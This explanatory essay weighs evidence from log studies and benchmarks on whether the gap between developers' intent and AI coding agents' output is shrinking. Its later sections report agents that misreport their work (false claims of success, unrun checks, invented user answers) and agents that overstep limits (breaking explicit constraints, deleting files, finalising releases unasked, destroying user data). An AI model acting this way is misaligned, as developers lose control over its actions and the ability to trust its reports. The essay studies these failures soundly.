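# How the gap between intended and delivered output changes as AI coding tools improve

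## What the gap is and how it is measured

AI coding tools use large language models to write or change software based on a developer's description in ordinary language. The gap is the difference between what the developer wanted and what the tool delivered, including any difference that no one notices.

The gap between what people intend and what their software does is older than AI. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls it the "intent gap" and considers it a permanent problem in software engineering, because people have always stated requirements loosely and left programmers to guess the rest. Lahiri thinks AI makes the gap worse, because it produces code faster than anyone can review it, and that code tends to look right even when it is wrong. It is just as natural to expect the opposite, since a more capable model should be better at working out what people mean.

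A developer's written instruction can differ from their intent, which is what they meant by it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 logged sessions, gives an example. A developer asks for pagination, meaning a long list split into separate pages with controls to move between them. The tool builds infinite scroll, where more items load as the reader moves down. A request that says only "pagination" leaves some room for this, since the list does arrive in portions, but it is not what the developer meant. If the request had specified numbered pages and a "next" button, the same code would have broken the instruction too.

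Only the developer can settle which reading of a request was right. Lahiri points out that there is no independent standard to check against, because the intent exists only in the user's head. The intent also changes. Tang and colleagues note that developers rarely give a full specification at the start and often change direction once they see what the tool has produced. Someone who gets numbered pages, tries them and then asks for infinite scroll has changed their mind, and the tool did nothing wrong. In a written record, this can look much like a case where the tool misunderstood the request.

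### From completing lines to working for hours

Early tools such as IntelliSense completed single words or symbols from the file the programmer had open. Around 2018 TabNine, and then GitHub Copilot, began to suggest whole functions, and from late 2022 ChatGPT let people ask for code in plain language. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) traces this history up to coding agents such as Devin and Claude Code, which read files, edit code and run commands by themselves to carry out a request. A session is one working conversation with an agent, and a turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) put the median turn in Claude Code, its own coding agent, at about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October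 2025 and January 2026, and systems that combine several agents were already working for hours. By November 2026 Anthropic was publishing a guide, *Building always-on agents* (2026), to agents that run indefinitely across many sessions.

### The path of a request

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the launch announcement for the company's agent, describes most of the steps from a request to finished code. The pagination request can go through the same steps.

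The developer types a prompt. The agent may also read the project's file of standing instructions, such as which tests to run and what style to follow. Catching the mismatch takes the least effort at this stage, because the agent can ask which kind of pagination the developer wants, or the developer can specify it without being asked.

The agent then edits files, runs tests, reads the errors and tries again, which in Codex at launch took between 1 and 30 minutes per task. A developer who is watching can sometimes interrupt the agent before it finishes its turn, though Codex at launch offered no way to redirect it mid-task. Tests catch code that crashes or breaks an existing feature. They are much weaker at catching a misread request, because an agent that has taken pagination to mean infinite scroll will write its new tests on the same assumption, and the tests will pass.

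When the agent finishes, it makes a commit, a set of changes saved to the project's history. Codex does this in an isolated copy of the project and shows the developer the result along with terminal logs and test output. The next step is verification, which is anything a person does to find out whether the code is right, such as reading, running or testing it. Verification matters most at this point because the person checking is the one who had the intent. The developer would notice the infinite scroll within ten seconds of opening the page. They can then repair the code by hand, throw it away, or respond with pushback, a message that corrects or rejects the agent's work or reports that it failed. OpenAI told its users that manual review of all agent-written code remained essential.

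If the developer is satisfied, or doesn't look, the change usually becomes a pull request, a proposal submitted for review before it joins the main project. A maintainer, a person responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it based on the project's needs and standards, and may never have seen the original prompt. A maintainer who knows that the project wanted numbered pages will send back a change that adds infinite scroll, but one who doesn't may approve it if the code is clean and well tested. After the merge, the mistake is caught only if someone uses the page and complains. Some code skips the review, since Codex also let developers bring changes directly into their own copy of the project.

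How many of these chances remain depends on how people run the tool. Jha and colleagues define levels of autonomy by what the human still approves. With autocomplete, the human approves every suggestion, and with a tool that edits several files, they approve each set of changes. Someone supervising an agent that runs commands approves individual commands or the risky steps. When the agent works unattended, the human approves only the finished outcome, such as a pull request. When the agent starts tasks on its own, the human sets policies and handles exceptions. The levels describe how people work with a tool, so two developers can use the same agent on the same task, receive the same infinite scroll, and have very different odds of noticing any gap between it and what they intended before it ships.

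### Four kinds of evidence

Nobody can measure the gap directly, because one side of it is in the developer's head. Researchers work with substitutes.

Surveys can reach the people who had the intent, including those whose code and conversations are private. But respondents can report only the mismatches they noticed and still remember, and a general impression that a tool "mostly gets it" doesn't measure how often mismatches occur. After surveying its own staff, Anthropic acknowledged that self-reports give only partial information, and then analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts.

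Such transcripts, or session logs, record what developers typed when something went wrong. Tang and colleagues study misalignment episodes, which are departures from instruction or intent that are visible because the developer objected. This method misses cases where the developer silently rejects the output or fixes the code directly in the editor. Developers tend to complain when an agent ignores an explicit constraint, but a small bug is often quicker to fix than to describe, so logs will overstate the share of ignored constraints and understate the share of small bugs.

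Measurements can also miss abandoned work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of logged sessions from public projects, used a language model to rate each session's success from 0 to 100 and found an average of 73.2. The paper calculates that the true average would be 65.9 if a further 10% of all sessions had been abandoned without being recorded and scored zero, and 51.2 if 30% had. Nobody knows the real percentage. A company with access to its own product's sessions can see some of this abandoned work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% of everyone else's. Anthropic still could not observe whether people got what they wanted, or whether they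 later used or discarded the code.

Logs also include interruptions that have little to do with the gap. When Anthropic sorted the reasons people interrupt Claude Code, the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Counting every interruption as a mismatch would overstate the gap. The studies also rely on language models to label the transcripts, which introduces labelling errors.

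One way to measure the gap is to track how much of an agent's code the developer keeps. Baumann and colleagues use two measures. Coding efficiency is the share of all the lines the agent wrote that reach the commit. The code survival rate is the share of the agent's final output that reaches the commit, which excludes lines the agent replaced itself. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines in all, replaces 10 of them, and leaves the developer with 90, of which 63 are committed. Coding efficiency is 63%, and the code survival rate is 63 of 90, or 70%. If the developer asked for the rewrite, that correction lowers coding efficiency but does not affect the code survival rate.

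Both measures record a decision to keep code, but developers can keep code without looking at it. Baumann and colleagues found that more of the agent's output survives in vibe coding sessions, which they define as those where the agent writes at least 99% of committed lines. They leave open whether the code was better or the scrutiny lower. When Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025, it meant accepting code with little inspection, but the 99% definition doesn't measure whether anyone read the code. Discarded code is ambiguous too, since people throw away experiments that did exactly what they asked. Neither measure captures a wrong explanation of how existing code works, because it leaves no lines to count.

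Reviewers' decisions on pull requests are the most plentiful evidence of the gap. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model (2026)* cites a collection of more than 456,000 pull requests that five leading agents wrote over six months, across more than 61,000 projects. A merge means that someone responsible for the project accepted the change, which is a harder test than whether the developer was privately satisfied. But the reviewer is often not the person who made the request, and can reject a change that does what was asked because the project never wanted the feature. Reviewers' decisions also don't show what happened before submission, so a pull request that took one prompt can look identical to one that took fifteen prompts from an angry user.

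None of the four measures detects a mismatch that nobody has noticed. For example, if no one has opened the infinite scroll yet, it still counts as a satisfied survey answer, a session without pushback, surviving lines and a merged pull request.

### Per turn, per task or per unit of work

Even if corrections are counted perfectly, whether the gap appears to grow or shrink can depend on what the count is divided by. Suppose a typical task with an old tool takes 10 turns and the developer pushes back on 40% of them, which makes 4 corrections. With a new tool, developers assign tasks three times as large, which take 20 turns each with pushback on 30%, making 6 corrections. Corrections have then risen per task but fallen per turn and per unit of work.

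| | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a task, in units of work | 1 | 3 |
| Turns per task | 10 | 20 |
| Turns with pushback | 40% | 30% |
| Corrections per task | 4 | 6 |
| Corrections per unit of work | 4 | 2 |

By these figures, the gap has shrunk from 40% to 30% per turn and halved per unit of work, but it has grown by half per task. A developer who finishes as many tasks a week as before now spends more of the week correcting the agent, and may well say in a survey that the tool has got worse. A colleague who gets through the same amount of work as before makes half as many corrections. The figures are consistent with both experiences. They also count every correction equally, although one may change a variable name and another may scrap an hour of the agent's work.

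Work per unit is the fairest basis for comparing tools, but software has no agreed unit of work. Anthropic has tried two substitutes, task difficulty and estimated price. In the study of its own staff, the average difficulty of Claude Code tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale between February and August 2025, while the number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. In the invented example, by contrast, larger tasks took more turns. The result is encouraging, but the scale doesn't show how many times larger a 3.8 task is than a 3.2 task, and fewer human turns could mean fewer corrections or less checking. In its later study of 400,000 sessions, the company estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace and found that the average value rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. The company describes these prices as coarse, but they do establish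 that the tasks were changing while researchers were collecting their logs. A trend in pushback over that period therefore combines changes in the tools with changes in what people asked of them.

An experiment can hold the task constant. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by an independent AI evaluator, randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5 on the same task, making a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight. The pilot measured speed, not the gap, but the same design could count corrections. However, a fixed task excludes a real effect of better tools, since people outside the laboratory use them to attempt bigger things.

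### Three answers

People who study this evidence disagree about where the gap is heading. Some think it is shrinking because more capable models interpret requests more accurately and write code that needs less correction. Others think the kinds of failure are changing, with faulty code making up a smaller share and ignored constraints and false reports of success a larger one. A third group thinks developers notice less of the gap because they check less, so fewer complaints would be poor evidence of better code.

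## The case that the gap is shrinking

A developer who asks for "pagination" relies on the tool to fill in the details. A weak model may apply only the general idea of splitting a long list into portions. A stronger one can read the project, find that every other list has numbered pages, and build the new one to match. So a more capable tool infers more of the intent from the same request. It also makes fewer mistakes in carrying out the request, and if it runs its own code, it can fix some of them before the developer sees the result. The same work then needs fewer corrections, though developers who take on larger tasks may still correct the tool as often as before.

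Several records of everyday use fit this account. Anthropic's staff intervened less, coding efficiency rose in the SWE-chat sessions, and the rate of misalignment episodes fell in the logs Tang and colleagues studied. But people were also changing what they asked the tools to do, so a cleaner test would be to give several models the same work and count the corrections.

### The same sessions with different models

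Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, built such a test at Meta. They turned 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents (just under 1%) into tasks that any agent can attempt. About half of the original sessions came from SWE-chat. They first used simple rules to remove sessions with too little conversation or code, and those where the human had written most of the final change. They then used a language model to filter out work that depended on something outside the project, such as a live service or private credentials. For each remaining session, an agent restored the project to an earlier saved state in a sealed environment and wrote checks for the result.

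Each task starts with the developer's real first message. The later messages can't be reused because they respond to what the original agent did. If the recorded developer wrote "no, numbered pages" and the new agent has already built numbered pages, the complaint makes no sense. A language model therefore plays the developer, working from a description of what that person wanted and when they tended to speak up. After every agent turn, it reads a summary of the work and decides whether to respond. By default it stays silent, but it can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement, or tell the agent to look at something external.

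Wu and colleagues then label each message from the simulated user and calculate a score for the run:

User Correction = corrections + 0.2 × nudges

In a correction, the user says the work is wrong, incomplete or off track. In a nudge, the user only hints at a problem, perhaps by asking whether the agent is sure about empty lists. A correction scores 1 and a nudge scores 0.2, so one correction and two nudges give a score of 1.4. The weight of 0.2 is a judgement call. New requests, neutral checks and approvals score 0, which keeps most changes of mind out of the total.

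A separate AI judge grades the final code against a list of goals fixed in advance for each task, and a run passes if it earns at least 85% of the weighted points. Seven models attempted all 109 tasks twice, using the same agent software.

| Model | Runs that passed | Tasks passed both times | User Correction per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 52% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 48% | 1.59 |
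| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 46% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 42% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 35% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 29% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 26% | 2.17 |

The best model needed the least correction and the weakest needed the most. Across the seven models, the correlation between pass rate and User Correction was −0.92, where −1 would mean the points fall exactly on a downward line.

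The comparison between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 is the most useful one here because it comes closest to following a single tool as it improves. User Correction fell from 1.59 to 1.38, or 13%, while the pass rate rose by five points. A second such pair in the table is less encouraging, because GLM-5.2 needed almost exactly as much correction as GLM-5.1, even though it passed more runs and was much more consistent.

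### What the correlation can support

The correlation is based on only seven models and depends mostly on the highest- and lowest-ranked. Without MiniMax-2.7, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.81. Among the four models ranked second to fifth, the relationship reverses. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 passed more often than the two GLM models but needed slightly more correction. These differences are tiny and may be noise, but the data don't show corrections falling with each step up in capability.

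The correlation is also partly built in, because one mistake can affect both numbers. If an agent forgets to handle empty lists, the simulated user may object, which raises User Correction. If the agent never fixes the problem, the judge marks the goal as missed, which lowers the pass rate. Wu and colleagues set out to test whether stronger models need less intervention to reach the same level of performance, but the models in the table reached different levels. A better test would compare how much correction was needed in runs that ended with equally good code.

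I don't think this sinks the result, though.

Corrections also give a model information, so a weak model that receives more of them gets more help. This should raise its pass rate and weaken the correlation, but the correlation stayed strong. An agent that gets more of the work right leaves less to correct, which is much of what people mean when they say the gap is shrinking.

SWE-Together's simulated user is a bigger worry. It cannot interrupt an agent during a turn, edit files itself or look at the screen, so it has to work out from text what a real developer would see in the browser. When four people compared simulated sessions with real ones, they took the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) compared the simulator with one of its own and reported a much less favourable result. In 96% of the replays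 with SWE-Together's simulator, it let the agent carry on at least once where the real user had stepped in. The agent had usually departed from the recording, and no scripted message fitted what it was now doing.

Kim and colleagues also tested the simulators directly on 89 recorded sessions. They told one agent to repeat the actions that the real developer had objected to and another to avoid them. The careful agent should do better with a good simulated user. On a score that combines goals met with messages needed, it won 66% of comparisons with the new simulator but only 56% with the SWE-Together simulator, a result not reliably better than chance. The SWE-Together simulator probably misses corrections that a real person would have made, especially for mistakes that the original agent never made. Nobody has shown whether that favours stronger or weaker models.

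The choice of tasks also limits the result. Wu and colleagues kept sessions with clear goals and checkable outcomes, and they acknowledge that the benchmark includes little ambiguous, open-ended work. It therefore provides more evidence about whether better models make fewer errors than about whether they guess the meaning of vague requests more accurately.

Even on these fairly clear tasks, Opus 4.8 received more than one correction per task, and 37% of its runs still fell short at the end. Some of that shortfall comes from the grading. The code saved from the original sessions passed only about 78% of the time, partly because some goals, such as explaining the cause of a bug to the user, can't show up in code.

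### Newer models on these tasks

The models in the June table are now at least a generation old. Kim and colleagues replayed 58 of the tasks with five newer models, using their own simulator.

| Model | Goals met | User messages per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | 6.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.1% | 6.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 6.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 7.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 57.9% | 6.2 |

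The pattern from June doesn't appear in these results. GPT-6 Luna met the fewest goals and needed the fewest messages, and across the five models the correlation between goals met and messages needed is close to zero. The messages include new requests as well as corrections, so these figures can't be compared with the 1.38 for Opus 4.8. A failing agent might also receive fewer messages because the simulated user gives up on a request after four turns without progress, and then never raises any later request that depended on it. For example, if the agent can't build the list, the user never raises the request about page numbers.

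Better models may infer more of what a brief request leaves out. When the opening request was brief, Opus 5.5 met 65.5% of goals, about the same as with detailed requests, while GPT-6 Luna dropped from 61.8% with detailed requests to 54.7% with brief ones. This is only a hint, because the brief and detailed requests belonged to different tasks and the simulated user could supply missing details later.

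The pass rates on SWE-Together's own leaderboard are harder to reconcile with a shrinking gap. When Kim and colleagues read it on 11 October 2026, Opus 5.5 had a pass rate of 61.5%, compared with the 63% reported for Opus 4.8 in June. The difference is fewer than two tasks out of 109, and the benchmark's setup may have changed in between. But the newer, more capable model showed no visible improvement on these tasks. The gap may have stopped narrowing, or the grading may leave too little room for better models to score higher.

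### What changed in 400,000 real sessions

Anthropic's study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 users between October 2025 and April 2026. It doesn't count corrections directly. Its closest measure is success, for which a language model reads the transcript and judges whether the person achieved what they set out to do. Other classifiers look for signs of success (passing tests, matching commits, and explicit thanks or approval from the user) and signs of failure (errors, repeated attempts and pushback). A session is a "verified success" if the model judges it successful and at least one hard sign supports that judgment.

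Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%. Most of the gap between 34% and 89% comes from how much proof each standard requires, since a developer who gets exactly what they wanted may end the session without running a test or saying thank you.

Success rates rose in both groups over the seven months. The estimated value of the tasks also rose, by about 43% for building new software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it. More valuable tasks are presumably harder on average, which should lower success rates. If the tools were getting better at delivering what people wanted, one would expect both success rates and task value to rise.

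The share of sessions with the tool spent mainly on fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. If agents leave fewer bugs behind, developers should need fewer sessions to fix them.

Another possible explanation for the fall in fixing is that people turned to other kinds of work. Operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, grew from 14% to 21% of sessions, and writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. Growth in those categories would shrink the share of fixing even if people fixed just as much code. Among sessions outside those categories, fixing fell from about 43% in October to 32% in April. Had it stayed at 43% of those sessions, its share of all sessions would still have dropped to about 26%. By this rough calculation, the shift to other work explains only around half of the fall.

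The fall in fixing is consistent with a shrinking gap but is weak evidence for one, because better code need not be the cause. Anthropic gives each session a single label, so a session in which a developer spends an hour correcting the agent while building a new feature counts as building. The fixing category also includes bugs that people wrote years before they had an agent. And the study leaves out sessions that run without a human present, which are a substantial part of Claude Code's use. If companies moved routine bug fixes into automated runs, those fixes would no longer appear in the data.

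### How much the user still has to supply

In the same study, Anthropic used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions, or about sixteen when Claude also made most of the planning decisions.

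Each decision that a user leaves to the agent can move the result away from what they had in mind. The agent makes four-fifths of the execution decisions, so a steady or rising success rate suggests that it usually chooses something the user can accept. However, the user may not have had a preference about many of these choices, or may not have noticed them.

Success still depended heavily on the user's expertise, meaning how well they knew the task. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. Sessions where the user appeared to be a novice reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or above. The rates of at least partial success were 77% for novices and 91–92% for the higher levels. These comparisons control for the kind of work, its estimated value, the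 month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. Each prompt from an expert led to about twelve actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice.

The advantage grew when things went wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, verified success was 4% for novices and 15% for experts.

The advantage of expertise counts against the strongest version of the argument, because if a tool could infer what people meant, it should matter less how well they explained it. Anthropic proposes watching whether this advantage starts to shrink, which may mean that models are supplying judgement that users now bring themselves. The advantage may look larger than it is, because the classifier rates expertise partly on how precisely the user gives directions and on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user, so a session that goes smoothly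 could make its user look more expert. Most of the difference is between novices and intermediates, which suggests that a working knowledge of the problem is enough to get most of the benefit.

### Random assignment with real users

Changes in the mix of work are less of a problem when models are assigned at random. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, runs a service where people bring their own tasks and each session uses a randomly chosen model. Old and new models therefore get the same kinds of requests from the same pool of users. The scores are based on whether users approve the result, whether they praise or complain, how the agent handles corrections, and two technical measures of its tool use.

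When the ranking launched in June 2026, its steerability score was based on whether corrections worked, so an agent that made many mistakes could score well if it fixed each one promptly. According to *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark with simulated users of different types, the current version also counts turns that needed no correction and the burden of repeated corrections. These additions make the score a much closer measure of the gap between intended and delivered output.

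Newer models generally score higher than their predecessors. In August, across all kinds of agent work, Arena (2026) scored Claude Opus 5 at +12.2% relative to the pool of models, against +9.8% for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol scored +10.9%, against +8.9% for GPT-5.5. By 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) drew on more than a million sessions and put Claude Fable 5.2 at 1,487 points and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, at 1,263. On task completion alone, Fable 5.2 led by 95 points. Results for OpenAI's models were more mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on the overall index, 1,313 to 1,279, but trailed it on task completion.

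This is the best evidence that newer tools leave real users more satisfied with the same kind of work. It doesn't measure how many corrections the tools save, because the index combines several signals and a point on it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of corrections per task. Some of the improvement also takes more time and money. The median coding task took Fable 5.2 an hour and cost $33, about twice as much of each as Fable 5.1 needed.

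Users can also approve code that contains more than they asked for, and this part of the gap does not appear to shrink as models improve. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) measured how much of each agent's change was necessary, and found almost no correlation (+0.07) with the share of tasks the model solved. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks, the correlation was −0.59, so the models that solved more tasks tended to make a larger share of unneeded edits. On changes that touched several parts of the code, about 73% of human developers' edits were necessary, compared with about 75% of the agents' edits.

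Arena's comparison of 27 models across 90,000 sessions, published in October, found that alignment was improving from one generation to the next. It also found frontier models deleting files without permission and reporting checks they had never run.

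## The case that the gap is changing kind

A coding agent can write excellent code and still break rules or misreport its work. One reason to expect this is how AI companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Code is easy to score by running tests, but it is much harder to score whether the agent obeyed "don't add any new libraries" or described its work honestly. If training mainly improves what the scores measure, faulty code should become rarer, and broken constraints and false reports of success should make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

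Suppose a developer asks for numbered pages and rules out new libraries. An older tool writes pages that crash. A newer one writes pages that work but still doesn't follow the request, because it adds a library. It also reports that it tested every page when it opened only the first.

### What developers objected to

The main evidence for this argument comes from Tang and colleagues, who combined two collections of public logs. About 12,200 of their 20,574 sessions took place in code editors such as Cursor, where the developer works alongside the agent with the files open. The other 8,300 or so, mostly from SWE-chat, ran at the command line, where developers tend to hand over larger pieces of work.

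The language model GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because an objection in turn 8 may make sense only beside an instruction in turn 3. It recorded every misalignment episode it found, with quotations from the log. Many of the 29,896 records were wrong. Some flagged behaviour that fell short of the model's own standards but that the developer never complained about. Others listed a step as skipped when the agent could have carried it out without leaving a trace in the chat. A second pass compared each record with its quotations and kept 16,118, or 54%. Two experts then checked 200 of these and judged 93% of them genuine.

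The model also sorted the episodes into seven forms. About 30% of episodes had more than one form, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Form | All | Editor | Command line | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% | Turned a minimal change to one database column into a full migration workflow |
| Misread intent | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% | Built infinite scroll when the developer wanted page controls |
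| Inaccurate self-reporting | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% | Reported ten out of ten tasks complete, after which the feature failed on a missing database column |
| Faulty implementation | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% | Wrote a test expecting the year 1961 where the existing code returned 1936 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% | Blamed outdated settings for build errors in the project's own files |
| Overreach | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% | Changed a slide's shape when the developer had only asked why it was in landscape |
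| Malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% | Used syntax that the developer's terminal didn't accept |

In 28% of the inaccurate self-reports, the agent had also broken a constraint, and it typically claimed to have met a condition that it visibly hadn't.

The logs are less informative about why agents break constraints. The model gave the cause of 74% of violations as "instruction-following failure", a label for cases where the agent ignored a clear instruction and nothing more specific explains it. The cause labels are also less reliable, matching the experts' judgement 72% of the time, compared with 84% for the form labels.

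### What the episodes cost

In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, an agent changed the configuration of a login system and, according to the developer, destroyed existing user data. Its next changes would have deleted the user accounts again. In most of the 11, an agent crossed an explicit limit, for instance by finalising a release without confirmation.

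These severity labels are the least reliable in the study, matching the experts' labels only 64% of the time. When Claude Opus 4.8 relabeled 500 sessions, it distinguished lost effort from minor damage differently, but the share of hard-to-reverse damage was still below 2%. Neither model's labels account for damage discovered after the session ended.

Tang and colleagues also report that 91.5% of resolutions came after the developer pushed back. This figure covers only the 1,504 episodes (9.3% of the total) whose resolution appears in the log, so it doesn't show that agents almost never correct themselves. The study also counts only mistakes that the developer objected to, which raises the figure. It leaves out, for example, an agent that misreads "pagination" but notices and builds numbered pages before the developer looks.

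### Editors and the command line

Developers objected less often at the command line (5.1 episodes per 100 turns) than in editors (13.2). Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table above gives a rough count for each form.

| Episodes per 100 turns | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| All forms | 13.2 | 5.1 |
| Constraint violations | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Inaccurate self-reports | 2.7 | 1.4 |
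| Faulty implementations | 3.0 | 0.4 |

Constraint violations make up half of all episodes at the command line and a third in editors, even though command-line tools produce fewer of them per turn. Their share is higher at the command line because faulty code is much rarer there. Command-line turns usually cover more work, so a per-task comparison might give a different result.

When something did break at the command line, the damage more often affected outside systems (7.8% of damaging episodes, compared with 1.6% in editors) and the state of the project, such as its version history or live website (31%, compared with 13%). Tang and colleagues think this is because command-line agents more often deploy software and call external services. The two settings also differ in which agents people use and what they ask for, so the comparison doesn't show that moving a given task to the command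 line would change how it goes wrong.

### Does the trend hold up?

From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per turn fell. Constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports came to make up a larger share of episodes, while faulty implementation, wrong diagnosis and overreach made up a smaller share. This is what we would expect if the argument from training is right.

However, command-line sessions became more common towards the end of the period, and that shift alone would have lowered the overall rate even if no tool had improved. Tang and colleagues published separate trends for editors and the command line only for each form's share, not for the overall rate.

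Their published figures allow a rough check. The fitted trend drops by 0.000264 episodes per turn per day, or about 12 episodes per 100 turns over the 15 months. Even if every developer had switched from editor to command line, the rate would have dropped by only about 8 episodes per 100 turns. The switch therefore probably doesn't explain the whole fall, though fitting a straight line to a sudden change can exaggerate its size.

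Developers were probably objecting to fewer broken constraints per turn in April 2026 than at the start, even though these made up a growing share of their objections. The overall rate of objections probably averaged no more than the editor rate of about 13 per 100 turns. If it averaged 13 and fell by 12 in a straight line, it went from 19 to 7, a drop of well over half. Constraint violations per turn could then have risen only if their share had grown to more than two and a half times its starting level. That seems unlikely, since even between editors and the command line the share differs only from 32% to 49%.

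The changes in share hold up unevenly when the settings are separated:

| Form | All sessions | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | Rose | No significant change | No significant change |
| Faulty implementation | Fell | Fell | No significant change |

The growing share of constraint violations is the best supported of these results. The rise in inaccurate self-reporting could come largely from the move to the command line, where it makes up a larger share of episodes. The estimated trend is upward in both settings, and a real rise at the command line would be hard to detect because most of those sessions fall within a few months. But the logs are not enough to establish that inaccurate self-reporting makes up a growing share of the gap in either setting.

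Even the rise in constraint violations might instead come from developers learning to spell out more of what they want, since mistakes that once counted as misread intent would then count as constraint violations. Nobody has measured how much of the rise comes from this change.

### Rules that stronger models still break

Tests with a known set of rules avoid this problem because researchers can count how many the agent broke. SWE-CC, a benchmark introduced in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), measures whether agents follow the policies of the software projects they work on. On average, agents broke 7.7 of the 22.6 policies that applied to a run. The best model complied with 63.8% of policies. This rose to 71.2% when the researchers gave it the policies directly, so failing to find them accounts for only a small part of the violations.

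Agents also follow some kinds of rules more reliably than others. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested agents on open-source projects that restrict or ban AI-written contributions. Agents opened the policy file in 3.5% of the 347 runs where the rules were in the project's own files. All four systems tested followed instructions to add a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, but instructions to withdraw finished work mostly failed. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, withdrew none of its 30 banned contributions, while a weaker model running in the same software withdrew 2 of 30.

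A difference of two cases is too small to show that stronger models are worse at this, but there is no sign that they are better. The pattern also fits the argument from training. An agent that has learned to finish tasks can easily add a disclosure while still finishing the task, but withdrawing the contribution means giving up the result.

### How often agents report success falsely

Several later studies compare what an agent said with the record of what it did, which catches false reports even when no developer objected.

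Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, prompted some of this work. Greenblatt described agents that oversell incomplete work, especially on difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, and acknowledged using them on tasks of this kind.

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, had Claude Opus 5 judge thousands of real sessions to find out how common overselling is in ordinary use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) defines overselling as leaving a reasonable user with the impression that the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the transcript supports. Claude found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions.

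Many of these cases are minor. One agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it had never seen the page, which was behind a login. Only 1.8% of sessions contained a severe case, in which the overselling was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one of those, an agent asked the user sixteen questions through a broken tool and got only empty replies. It invented an answer to each question and saved the answers in the project as the user's decisions, and the user then asked where they had come from.

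Across 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions, the judge found overselling in just 5.7% and severe overselling in 0.1%. The rate seems to depend heavily on who uses an agent and for what.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, took a random sample of SWE-chat sessions and checked one work report from each against the agent's records. Of 435 reports, 37.2% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. One agent reported building a list with infinite scroll, but the list had a "Load more" button. A developer who wanted infinite scroll and read only the report would have believed they had it.

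This figure is close to Transluce's, but both studies drew on the same collection of sessions, so their results are only partly independent. Neither study measured change over time.

Yang and colleagues also examined 339 false or unsupported claims from Tang and colleagues' self-reporting episodes, all of which the agent had admitted when challenged. In 69%, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing a lot of real work. One agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request hadn't changed. Sorting out a false claim took a median of three user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, though the slowest tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes.

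### Whether better models report more honestly

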